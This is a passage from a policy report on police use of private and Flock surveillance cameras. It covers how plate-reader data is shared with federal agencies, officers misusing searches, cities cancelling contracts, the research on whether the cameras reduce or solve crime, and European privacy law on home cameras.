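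New Orleans offers the clearest sign that an ordinance changed police behaviour. Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts because she feared they broke the 2022 law. Project NOLA said police requests for its video then fell by nearly 80% between May and September 2025, after supervisors allegedly warned officers they could be disciplined for using the system. Wollenweber found no written order to stop, but supervisors may have warned officers orally. If Project NOLA's figure is right, the ordinance had a large effect once officers believed somebody might enforce it, about two years after the alerts began.

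## Where shared data goes after it is given

City rules bind a city's own departments, but the data those departments hold can leave the city in seconds. Suppose a woman visits a friend, and the Flock camera at the gate of the friend's homeowners' association photographs her number plate. The association chose to share its sightings with the local police, but people it has never dealt with decide whether this one is shared any further.

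### From the gate to a federal agent

The association's sharing setting is enough to send the sighting to the local police. Officers may not need to search for it, because Flock's software checks plates against hot lists that include the FBI's national crime database (Stanley, 2022, *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*). Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, has called the police the company's "actual end-user", because officers may be the main viewers of pictures from a camera that an association or a motel pays for.

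A setting in a police department's Flock account opens its records to other states. About 75% of Flock's police customers had enrolled in National Lookup, the tool for searching across jurisdictions, according to *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025). Massachusetts departments that shared through Flock's network gave 7,000 agencies and organisations access to their records.

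Michigan Public (2026) reported that many city officials learned only afterwards that federal agencies had searched their data. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The city shut down its cameras and covered them.

How widely a private camera's sightings are shared is less certain, because the figures researchers have published from search logs do not separate private cameras from police ones. A board that wanted to know would have to check its own settings and ask the police about theirs.

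Federal officers can get a camera sighting by asking local police to search for it. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 that local police were running searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had no contract with Flock. Some searches were done at the federal government's request and others as an "informal" favour. In Virginia, the Warren County Sheriff's Office confirmed to the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism that it had run immigration searches because federal agents asked. An analyst there worked closely with federal agencies. The office has since stopped these searches.

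Flock itself gave some federal agencies access through pilot programmes. Customs and Border Protection regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One police department said it had not known it was sharing data with the agency. Flock then paused all its federal pilots. Senator Ron Wyden wrote in a letter, published in 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*, that the Secret Service, the Navy's criminal investigators and a division of ICE also had access. The ICE division had run nearly 200 searches.

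### What the search logs show

Each search leaves a log entry that includes the agency's name and the reason the officer typed. Journalists and campaigners have used open-records laws and lawsuits to obtain millions of these entries.

| Who examined the logs | Searches covered | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | More than 12 million, by over 3,900 agencies, December 2024 to October 2025 | Hundreds connected with political protests |
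| 404 Media | Searches that reached the cameras of Danville, Illinois, June 2024 to May 2025 | More than 4,000 with a possible immigration purpose |
| Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism | More than 7 million searches of Virginia data by outside agencies in 12 months | About 3,000 related to immigration |
| Institute for Justice | 230,000 in Norfolk, Virginia, over two years | Three brief reasons account for nearly a third |

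About one in 2,300 of the Virginia searches was identifiably about immigration, so police evidently use the network mostly for other things. The true number may be higher, because a search can't be identified as immigration-related if an officer helping ICE types only "investigation" as the reason. However, 404 Media's total may overcount immigration searches, because it includes those with only a "potential" immigration focus, some of which may have concerned something else.

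Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, cancelled its contract after news reports that police across the country had searched its data millions of times. Hardly any of those officers were likely interested in Bridgewater itself. EFF found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks at once, even with no reason to think a car has left the region, and each such search covers every town that shares. A total this large therefore mostly reflects how widely the town shared its data.

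EFF's review of its findings also describes discriminatory searches aimed at Romani people.

### The search for a woman who had had an abortion

On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, ran two Flock searches for one woman's car. He gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Logs obtained by EFF show that he searched a week of records from 17,684 cameras, and then a month of records from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. The wider search included cameras in Illinois and Washington State, which protect access to abortion. Spokane County's cameras were among those searched, according to RANGE Media.

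In *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide*, Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies were trying to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated his account, saying that she was a missing person and that the county had never criminally investigated her. It also called the coverage misleading.

Records released later contradict much of this. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman had taken abortion pills about two weeks before her partner reported her to the sheriff's office. Deputies collected the photographs and packaging he had kept and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Prosecutors said state law did not allow it. About a week after the searches, the woman came to the sheriff's office. Deputies questioned her and read her text messages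 about the abortion before they learned that she had come to report her partner for choking her and holding a gun to her head. He was later charged over the assault.

In a report dated 5 June, after the story had become national news, the sergeant wrote that officers at the house had found a large amount of blood and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. The detective, who was at the house when the sergeant was not, did not mention any blood, and the sergeant did not explain the reason he had typed for the search. He may well have been worried about the woman, but even if he ran the search for her safety, King was wrong to tell reporters that she had never been under investigation.

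Langley defended the search to Forbes as a sign that "everything's working as it should be". The public learned of the search only because the sergeant typed a frank reason. If he had entered "welfare check", the entry would have looked like thousands of others.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

Authorities have charged at least 50 officers with using plate readers for unauthorised purposes or accused them of doing so, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had looked up wives, girlfriends, former partners and their new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 cases.

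The police chief of a small town near Atlanta used Flock to search for his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted the woman about where she had been. She installed cameras at home and asked a mechanic three times to look for a tracker on her car. He eventually told her he had used Flock, but only once. She found the other searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects released search logs. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

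Flock says such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users, and 50 officers would be about one in 2,800. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the problem "truly a nonissue" and credited Flock with exposing the officers. He has a point about the evidence, since every plate search is logged and some of these officers left hundreds of entries, whereas an officer who follows someone in his own car leaves no log.

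However, logs help catch misuse only if someone reads them. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, updated in September 2026, examined dozens of cases and found that most came to light because victims complained, while departments' own investigations first uncovered only a few. The number of known cases has since grown as departments and reporters have started checking. The institute's wider database now lists 279 incidents, although these include camera errors as well as misuse. Fifty is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many officers a thorough audit of every department would find.

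### What a vague reason hides

The reasons officers enter for their searches are often too brief for an auditor to judge the search. In Norfolk, the three most common reasons were "cj", "stolen" and "inv". One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

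Many searches labelled only "stolen" probably are for stolen cars, so a short reason is not evidence of abuse, but a supervisor cannot check it without a case number. A false reason can also look more legitimate than a vague one. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to find out whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted searching for her car and labelling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

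Officers can disguise their reason for a search more easily than a pattern of searches. In Pinellas County, Florida, local reporters noticed odd patterns in the sheriff's audit data, and a deputy was arrested over about 300 searches for a woman he wanted to date. Flock's "audit assistance" feature, introduced in April 2026, checks for the same signs, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. Flock said that a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the feature flagged their searches. But the feature is optional, and only about one in four departments had turned it on by August. It would also be less likely to catch an officer who needs to find someone only once.

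Flock now requires a reason for every search, and departments can also require a case number. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that every search should need one, because it would "make lying harder and detection easier". But EFF says officers can reuse a genuine number. Langley told Forbes, "I don't think it's our job to police the police," and has resisted calls for the company to restrict officers further.

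Even a complete and accurate log records only the search, not whether the officer then called a federal agent or a friend with the result.

### The company's own right to share

Flock can retain a legal right to disclose a department's data even if the department turns off sharing. The ACLU of Massachusetts found this right in Flock's default agreement after requesting records from more than 80 police departments. The customer grants the company a "worldwide, perpetual" licence to disclose the agency's data "for investigative purposes". According to Stanley's 2025 article, this covers disclosure to federal and local agencies even if a department has restricted the data to its own officers. Boston's police negotiated different terms, so a customer with enough bargaining power can evidently change the clause.

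Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared". This can be consistent with the licence, because a department's settings determine which other agencies can run searches, while the licence covers what Flock itself may do. Flock may be describing its practice accurately even though its contract permits more, and Stanley does not report a case in which Flock used the clause to override a department. Still, a department that signs the default terms is relying on Flock not to do so. Hillsborough, North Carolina, ended its relationship with Flock in October 2025 over contract language of this kind.

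Flock also says it has strengthened its controls on sharing. It announced a filter to block "impermissible" searches and promised Wyden that it would protect Oregon drivers' data from out-of-state searches about immigration or abortion. EFF considers these measures cosmetic because an officer can get past a filter by typing something vague. Wyden later concluded that Flock was not interested in fixing the problem and that local officials could best protect residents by removing the cameras.

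### Many cameras behind one login

Pooling also creates a security risk, because someone who breaks into a cloud platform may see the feeds of thousands of customers instead of one shop's recordings. Stanley's 2022 paper gives the example of Verkada, the camera company whose systems can link to Fusus. Hackers broke into Verkada, and it emerged that the company had been secretly tapping into its customers' cameras. The paper also cites a report that Ring had given workers access to every Ring camera in the world. Operators can also expose video through carelessness, as Project NOLA did when it left videos of suspects in open online folders.

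Weak control of police accounts has a similar effect. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer who allegedly used a colleague's Flock login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search the network while suspended. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, found several Flock cameras and could not tell who owned them or whether anyone had access to the data.

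A stolen login is more useful to a thief when the platform holds more kinds of data. In March 2026 the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the police in that Californian city, reviewed proposals to add fixed cameras, drones and voluntary private camera feeds to the Flock platform, which already held the city's license plate records. The private feeds could show places that no plate reader covers, such as the inside of a shop.

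### What leaving achieves

Little may change when a police department lets a contract lapse, as the Los Angeles police did with Flock. The three-year agreement expired on 11 July 2026, and the police suspended their use of 138 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The department wanted clearer terms on who owns the data and who else can see it. It also sought financial penalties if Flock shared data with agencies that did not follow local rules, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements*.

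Many residents welcomed the end of the police contract with Flock, but four days later they learned that the police were negotiating a new one. Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA* (2026) puts the number of Flock cameras in the city in the hundreds. If that count is right, many are not owned by the police but by others, presumably largely residents' associations and businesses, and the end of the police contract gave those owners no reason to switch their cameras off. Councilwoman Ysabel Jurado asked what role private donations had played in expanding the network and what would happen to the data already collected (Los Angeles Council District 14's *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Issues Statement*). The police and Flock still had no deal in September, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest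 impact* (2026).

Other local governments have ended their contracts. The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 that had cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, nearly all of them with Flock. The count excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier, but it is slightly too high because it lists Newport, Kentucky, for example, twice and includes some contracts that have yet to run out. A separate count by the campaign group Secure Justice, which includes suspensions, reached 214 for the period from 2021 to the end of August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Ninety of those came in August. Flock says it operates in more than 6,000 communities, so fewer than one in 20 has left.

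Residents' objections and worries about privacy are the most common reasons in the institute's list. Others are more specific:

- **Sharing:** Police in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, and several neighbouring agencies left together after learning that their data had gone out of state.
- **Misuse:** Stow, Massachusetts, cancelled after officers misused the system.
- **Results and cost:** Salida, Colorado, cited a lack of results, and Itasca County, Minnesota, called the contract "easy money to cut".
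- **State decisions:** Several Florida counties left after the state revoked permits for cameras on its roads, and Hewitt, Texas, lost its state funding.

A local government's decision to shut down its cameras does not always take effect or last. Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed 16 cameras in October 2025, but technicians from Flock, the vendor, installed two more in late November under an old work order. The City of Cambridge (2025) called this a "material breach of our trust" and terminated the contract. The Record reported that a resident of Eugene, Oregon, discovered from an online portal that cameras were still collecting data after the city had asked for a shutdown. Techdirt's *Flock (Again!) Activates A Camera System* (2026) reports that Littleton, Massachusetts, voted in May 2026 to shut down six cameras, and police later found that Flock had restored their power.

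The Cambridge case looks like a clerical mistake, and other cases may be too, but they still show that a customer may not control the equipment on its own streets. Police in Dayton, Ohio, covered their cameras with bin bags partly because they were unsure whether the cameras were still active (404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*). *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some departments were unplugging or removing cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests.

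Once a town's cameras are actually off, the town stops adding sightings to the network, so outside agencies have no new data from the town to search. Residents still pass cameras that belong to others. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments' cameras remain inside the city limits. A private gate camera would also keep recording unless its owner cancelled.

When some departments leave, though, others may follow, because each pays partly for access to the others' records. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its contract, in part because the system had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

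## Whether the partnerships reduce or solve crime

How much a city loses by switching its cameras off depends on their effect on crime. Supporters claim that cameras prevent crime and that they help police solve it. These claims need separate evidence, because a camera can help solve a robbery even if the robber never noticed it.

Researchers usually measure how well police solve crime by the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police close. Police clear most cases by arresting and charging someone. They can also clear a case "by exceptional means" when they have enough evidence for an arrest but cannot make one, for instance because the suspect has died. A cleared case may not end in a conviction, and police sometimes arrest the wrong person.

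### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Suppose a city has 600 petrol stations, and the number of crimes at each one in a year is as random as the roll of a die, with an average of 3.5. The city puts cameras at the 100 or so stations that had six crimes. The next year those stations average 3.5, so crime there falls by 42% even if the cameras do nothing. This is called regression to the mean. Comparing them with the other 500 stations makes the error worse, because crime at those rises by 17%, from an average of three to 3.5. A fair comparison needs stations that also had six crimes but got no cameras.

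Crime is less random than a die roll because some places are dangerous every year, so the distortion is usually smaller. But owners tend to join after a period of unusually high crime. *Project Greenlight Detroit* (Circo, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) found that reported crime at Detroit businesses generally rose just before they enrolled in the city's live camera programme.

Citywide trends also make it hard to isolate a camera programme's effect. Shootings in Detroit were already falling before Project Green Light began in 2016, from 1,572 in 2011 to 1,280 in 2015. They fell to 995 by 2019, but police were running several other programmes against violence in those years. Cameras may also displace crime. A 2013 Spanish study that Circo and colleagues review found signs that property crime had shifted beyond the cameras' view. A camera programme can also change how much crime gets recorded,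 because an owner who expects officers to come has more reason to call them.

### What ordinary public cameras achieve

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes using published evaluations, rates public surveillance cameras "promising" for reducing crime overall, as well as property and vehicle crime, but "ineffective" against violent crime. Better street lighting gets much the same ratings. A network of contributed cameras would improve on city-owned cameras only if it reduced crime more, or reduced it as much for less money.

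The earlier evidence on solving crimes is somewhat more encouraging. Circo and colleagues summarise a 2017 analysis of more than 250,000 crimes on British railways, in which investigators had video in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. A 2018 study in Taipei found that cameras did little to lower crime but that police cleared more robberies and burglaries.

### Detroit's Project Green Light

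Green Light has the best independent evaluations of any programme built on private cameras. But it combines cameras with bright lights, signs, priority response to calls and extra patrols, so no result can be credited to the cameras alone.

Circo and colleagues, most of them at Michigan State University, compared 623 premises that joined between 2017 and 2019 with 1,136 that had not. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in crime at the non-members' premises from the change at the members', to remove citywide trends. This method assumes that crime in the two groups would have moved in parallel if none had joined, which is doubtful if businesses join when their crime is unusually high.

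The evaluation found no measurable change in violent crime. Reports of property and disorder crimes went up, and total reports rose by about 0.26 per business per quarter. The evaluators convert this to 162 extra reports over three years, but 0.26 reports for each of 623 businesses is 162 in a single quarter, so the three-year total was probably higher.

They suspect that owners were reporting more crime, although actual crime had not increased. Owners they interviewed said they were more likely to call because they expected a response. But data on the first businesses to join point to a different explanation. According to CrimeSolutions, calls from the public stayed about the same at those businesses, while calls started by officers increased. The police estimated that they made over 40,000 special patrol visits a year to Green Light sites, and officers who visit more often will find more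 incidents to record.

Similarly, two later papers by members of the same team found no significant effect on violent or disorder crime. The 2021 paper matched 87 early members with 201 businesses that had similar crime levels and neighbourhoods, and the 2023 paper compared 560 members with 1,172 other addresses. The evidence on property crime is unsettled. CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile* (2024) reported a significant fall after one year, but in the current profile CrimeSolutions considers the evidence insufficient for a rating. In WDET's *Justice Department gives Detroit crime reduction programs ‘no effects’ ratings*, Giovanni Circo, the lead evaluator, said of a definitive reduction in crime that "we don't necessarily have the evidence".

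The 2020 evaluation did credit Green Light with reducing carjackings. Between 2017 and 2019, they fell 46% (from 28 to 15) at premises that had joined or would later join, and 21% (from 14 to 11) at the comparison premises. If carjackings in the first group had also fallen 21%, there would have been 22 in 2019. The evidence for an effect is therefore a difference of about seven carjackings, which could easily be due to chance.

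The results on solving crimes look better:

| Crime, 2017–19 | Cleared, Green Light cases | Cleared, other cases | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carjacking | 26 of 68 (38%) | 135 of 722 (19%) | Yes |
| Robbery | 59 of 404 (15%) | 735 of 6,487 (11%) | Yes |
| Non-fatal shooting | 20 of 66 (30%) | 412 of 1,700 (24%) | No |
| Homicide | 5 of 11 (45%) | 299 of 706 (42%) | No |

Altogether, police cleared 110 of the 549 Green Light cases, about 20 more than they would have at the comparison cases' clearance rate. But the Green Light group included crimes near a member's premises if its cameras had captured some evidence, so the researchers selected cases partly for having video. They also chose comparison cases that were far from any member and so may have happened in different kinds of places. The true gain could therefore be smaller.

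### Real-time crime centres

Most studies of crime centres test the whole operation, including the analysts. Police in Chicago opened centres in 20 districts between 2017 and 2019. Arietti (2024), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, used the staggered openings to compare districts with and without a centre, month by month. The centres raised clearance rates by an estimated 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. These proportional increases would raise the average clearance rates over the study period from about 40% to 42% for violent crime and from 16.5% to 18.5% for property crime.

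These modest gains depend partly on counting exceptional clearances as solved cases. When Arietti left them out, the results for violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant, but the result for all crimes together still was. Almost half of the cleared violent cases, excluding homicides, were exceptional clearances. The centres cost about $10.6 million to set up.

Studies of individual cases report much larger effects. Arietti describes a 2023 study from Miami in which violent cases that received help from the crime centre had 66% higher odds of being cleared than a sample that did not. If police normally solved 40% of such cases, that would mean solving about 53% with the centre's help. In Hartford, Connecticut, Barao and Mastroianni (2025) found that shooting cases with associated video were over four times more likely to be cleared. The researchers in both cities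 adjusted for other features of the cases, but some differences are hard to adjust for. A shooting on a busy street in daylight is more likely to be on video and to have witnesses, and detectives may search harder for video when they already have a suspect.

The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reports that officers are three times more likely to arrest the offender when they work with crime-centre analysts, based on 220,000 emergency responses over nine months. This comparison has the same problem, because analysts presumably join the calls where they can be most useful, such as those with a suspect still nearby and a camera in range. The announcement does not mention any adjustment for this. University of Pennsylvania evaluators are studying the centre independently for the city's inspector general.

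*The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (2025) compared matched shootings in Chicago and found that neither technology improved clearance, alone or combined. Police did clear more non-fatal shootings where a crime centre, whose staff use the cameras, was operating. The study included the centres only as a control variable, so whether they help solve shootings needs further research.

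Chicago also has teams that collect and process video for detectives, including footage from private cameras (Chicago Mayor's Office, 2019). Footage requests have a similar purpose. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *More and better video evidence for police investigations of shootings* (2025) found that investigations had considerably more video after the teams started work. It could not determine whether the teams solved more cases, because there were too few homicides during the pilot period.

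The evidence on whether the centres prevent crime is conflicting. An evaluation of Chicago's centres in 2019 estimated that they reduced crime by between 3% and 17%. Baltimore copied the model, and *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (2025) examined ten years of the city's data. Recorded crime generally rose in the districts that got a centre, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors. The researchers think police were probably detecting more of the crime that was already happening. If they are right, recorded crime is a poor measure of whether these centres prevent crime.

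Atlanta has one of the largest networks of contributed cameras. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reported that the cameras had not improved the city's clearance rates. This is evidence against a dramatic effect, but it is another before-and-after comparison, and the rates might have fallen without the cameras.

### Plate readers

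Police bought plate readers long before anyone had tested them well. About two-thirds of American agencies with more than 100 officers had them by 2016, according to the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*. The strongest early studies were two randomised experiments with readers mounted on patrol cars. One found no detectable effect on car theft. In the other, in Arizona, the readers led to more arrests and more recovered cars but did not reduce theft.

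Fixed cameras, the kind that residents' associations buy, work differently because they watch a road all the time. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines a network of nearly 100 in Charlotte, North Carolina. Other researchers often cite it as evidence that plate readers help to solve car thefts and robberies. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that, once the study accounted for differences between cases, the improvement could have been due to chance.

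Police in Atlantic City, New Jersey, which is on an island, put plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes afterwards, but no reduction in violent crime as a whole. The city had started another anti-crime programme in the same month, as Reason Foundation notes, so the study could not separate their effects. The cameras also broke down so often that they covered traffic for only 61% of the hours they should have, according to City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

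The best evidence so far is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, who summarised it in City Journal. They used the dates on which 216 agencies switched on their first Flock camera to compare those agencies with about 1,800 others of similar size (Reason Foundation puts the number of comparison agencies at 3,108). In the first year, car theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies, and other property crime did not fall by as much. Flock supplied the dates but no funding, and says it had no role in the design or results (*Independent Study*, 2026).

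Mourtgos and Adams also found that car theft clearances rose by about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras were installed. They explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. Such a push could also explain the 11% drop, since a special squad or a campaign about steering locks would reduce car theft without affecting other property crime. Flock adds that the drop was largest where car theft had been worst, and takes this as a sign that cameras help most where the problem is greatest. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, though the comparison agencies partly guard against this.

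A 16% rise is small in absolute terms because police nationally made arrests in only 8.2% of car thefts in 2023. It would bring that rate to about 9.5%. The cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen cars that police recovered, but owners of recovered cars typically got them back about six hours sooner.

These results are for police departments, so they do not measure the effect of an association adding its own gate camera to a network that police already have.

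### Doorbells and the less studied routes

Ring's early publicity relied on a 2015 trial in Wilshire Park, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, where about a tenth of homes got its doorbells. The company reported that burglaries fell by 55%. MIT Technology Review examined the area's crime data in 2018 and found that any benefit had not lasted, since there were more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years. A neighbourhood that small has few burglaries, so a few more or fewer can produce a large percentage change.

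Sound studies of whether camera registries, footage requests, privately run networks and disclosures that firms initiate reduce or solve crime are hard to find. The available numbers mostly measure activity rather than effects on crime. Ring owners sent police in Providence 168 videos, which shows that neighbours will respond to a request but not whether the videos helped solve crimes. Project NOLA lists arrests but has no comparison group, so the list can't show whether its cameras led to more of them.

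### How Flock counts solved crimes

Flock Safety has made the boldest claims about solving crime. Its *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) puts the number of crimes solved with its technology at over 700,000 a year. The company surveyed customers in the spring of 2023, combined their answers with FBI data in a regression, and extended the results to all its customers, according to its *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve anyway*.

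Flock employees did the study, and two academics oversaw it. 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reported that one of the academics had come to question how it was done. That academic, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, said he would have handled things very differently if he had known more about Flock's approach, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls* (2024).

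Flock also claimed in 2024 that one additional camera per sworn officer "correlates with" a 9.1% increase in clearance rates. For a department with 200 officers, that would mean 200 more cameras. Departments that can afford so many probably differ from others in ways that also help them solve crimes.

Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), based on a survey of nearly 700 police agencies, estimates that Flock assisted in 20% of cleared cases in places where police use it, and in about a million investigations in 2025. The 20% figure comes from 307 agencies' estimates of their own share, which Flock weighted by each agency's recorded crime. The weighting stops small departments from counting too much, but it doesn't make the agencies' guesses more accurate. Flock checked that the agencies that answered resembled its other customers in population, but agencies that like the product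 may still have been more likely to reply.

The new estimate also casts doubt on Flock's 2024 figure of 10% of reported crime, which dates from when the company was smaller. Flock says its customers handle at least 40% of crime nationally. If they clear crimes at a typical rate, 20% of their cleared cases would be roughly 8% of cleared cases nationally. Because most reported crimes are never solved, that is less than 5% of reported crime.

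Both surveys asked whether Flock was involved, not whether police would have failed without it. In the 2026 survey, 42% of agencies said Flock had a part in recovering at least half of the stolen cars in their area, yet Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable rise in the share recovered. Both findings can be true if the cameras often find cars that an owner or a patrol would have found anyway. Flock fairly describes its figures as "directional estimates", but a city council that hears "one in five" may take it as the share of crimes that would otherwise go unsolved.

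### What individual cases can show

Police often argue for the partnerships with examples, some of them impressive. Rich Slavin, deputy police chief of Scottsdale, Arizona, told a meeting of the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a policing research organisation, about a wanted man whose vehicle turned up in a shopping mall car park. Crime-centre staff used the mall's cameras and a drone to guide officers to him, and police then discovered that he was also wanted for a murder in Manhattan (PERF, 2026). In Seattle, an analyst checking on a reported overdose noticed a man whose clothes matched those of a suspect in an assault two weeks earlier. Officers arrested him within an hour.

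In 2026, three juveniles were suspected of a series of shootings in Austin, Texas, which had turned off its plate readers the year before. According to a Flock statement quoted in Police1's *Austin mayor, top cop*, police in neighbouring Manor used that city's Flock network to find the suspects' vehicles. Austin's mayor, Kirk Watson, said that readers would probably have helped and called on the city to reconsider.

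Cases like these show that a camera can provide a lead when police need one. That matters even though the averages are modest, because solving a single murder may be worth a great deal. But the cases come from police and vendors, who have no reason to publicise searches that found nothing. The cases also can't show how often the cameras help, or whether officers would have caught the same person a day later by other means. The Austin case comes closest to a comparison, since one town had readers and the other did not, but it covers only one series of crimes.

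### What private cameras and AI add

The most direct test of linking private cameras took place in Detroit before Green Light expanded. The police connected existing private cameras downtown to their crime centre, mainly to reduce thefts from parked cars. Circo and colleagues cite a 2018 evaluation that suggested a 13% decline in these thefts. Because the cameras were already there, this is better evidence of the effect of the link to police than Green Light's results are. But the evaluation covered one type of crime in one part of one city, and drivers in other districts may have seen no benefit.

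None of the larger studies separates the effect of contributed cameras from that of the cameras police already had. Any gain from AI is even harder to isolate. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, evaluated Milwaukee's effort to add plate recognition and cameras linked to gunshot detectors to its existing network. Milwaukee also installed new cameras and changed how staff ran the system, so it is difficult to credit any improvement to the software. Plate recognition is also older than re-identification or searching video by a written description. Those newer tools may save detectives many hours without changing how many crimes they solve.

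A city could test fairly cheaply whether contributed cameras reduce or help solve crime. If more owners volunteer than it can connect at once, it could choose by lottery which cameras to connect first, then compare crime and arrests near those cameras with crime and arrests near the ones still waiting.

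## Which rules reach voluntary monitoring

Europe, Britain and some American states and cities already restrict voluntary sharing at one of four points: when a camera records, when footage or records pass to the state, when software analyses them, and when police or prosecutors use the results. A rule on recording applies to the shopkeeper who owns the camera but may not limit what a detective does with the footage, while a rule on analysis applies to the detective no matter who owns the camera.

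### Recording the street

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers almost anyone who records identifiable people. It exempts purely personal or household activity, such as keeping an address book. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a home camera qualifies for this exemption. The facts of the case would be familiar to many owners of doorbell cameras.

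Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic in October 2007, after unknown attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It covered his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. Within two days somebody shot at another window with a catapult. Two suspects were identified from the recording, which went to the police and became evidence in the criminal case. One of the suspects then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had filmed people in the street without their consent, had not told them who was recording them or why, and had not registered the system.

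The court held that the household exemption does not cover a camera that films a public space, even partly. An owner like Ryneš can still use such a camera if he has a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, provided that the rights of the people he films do not outweigh it. The ruling interpreted a 1995 directive that the GDPR has replaced, but lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, applies the ruling to the same exemption in the GDPR.

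A person filmed in Europe can therefore ask a neighbour to justify filming the street, and complain to a regulator about the answer. But the ruling does little to restrain the police. They had already used the film of the catapult attack, and the only person the data protection office faulted over the recording was the victim who made it.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules, including the household exemption, when it left the EU. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a judge at Oxford County Court heard a case about a man whose Ring doorbell and cameras recorded his neighbour. The judge accepted that protecting his home could justify the doorbell's video, but not recording sound from far away or pointing a camera at the neighbour's parking space. The decision does not bind other judges because it came from a county court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, advises householders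 whose cameras look beyond their boundary to put up a sign, delete old footage and answer people's requests to see recordings of themselves. It rarely acts against individual householders, so a neighbour who objects may have to sue.

Shops that match faces need a stronger justification, because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. A shop normally needs each customer's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list several systems that did not meet this requirement. The Dutch regulator stopped a supermarket from using live face matching against shoplifters, and authorities in France and Spain objected to similar systems at football grounds.

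The ICO has been more accommodating. In 2023 it closed an investigation of Facewatch, a company that alerts British shops when someone on its watchlist walks in. Facewatch had agreed to focus on repeat offenders and more serious offences, and the ICO accepted that the company had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime. British supermarkets could therefore receive alerts about shoplifters, even though the British rules closely resemble the Dutch ones, at least on paper.

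American law has no general counterpart to *Ryneš*. A householder can usually film the pavement without giving a reason, and most of the limits on private recording concern biometrics:

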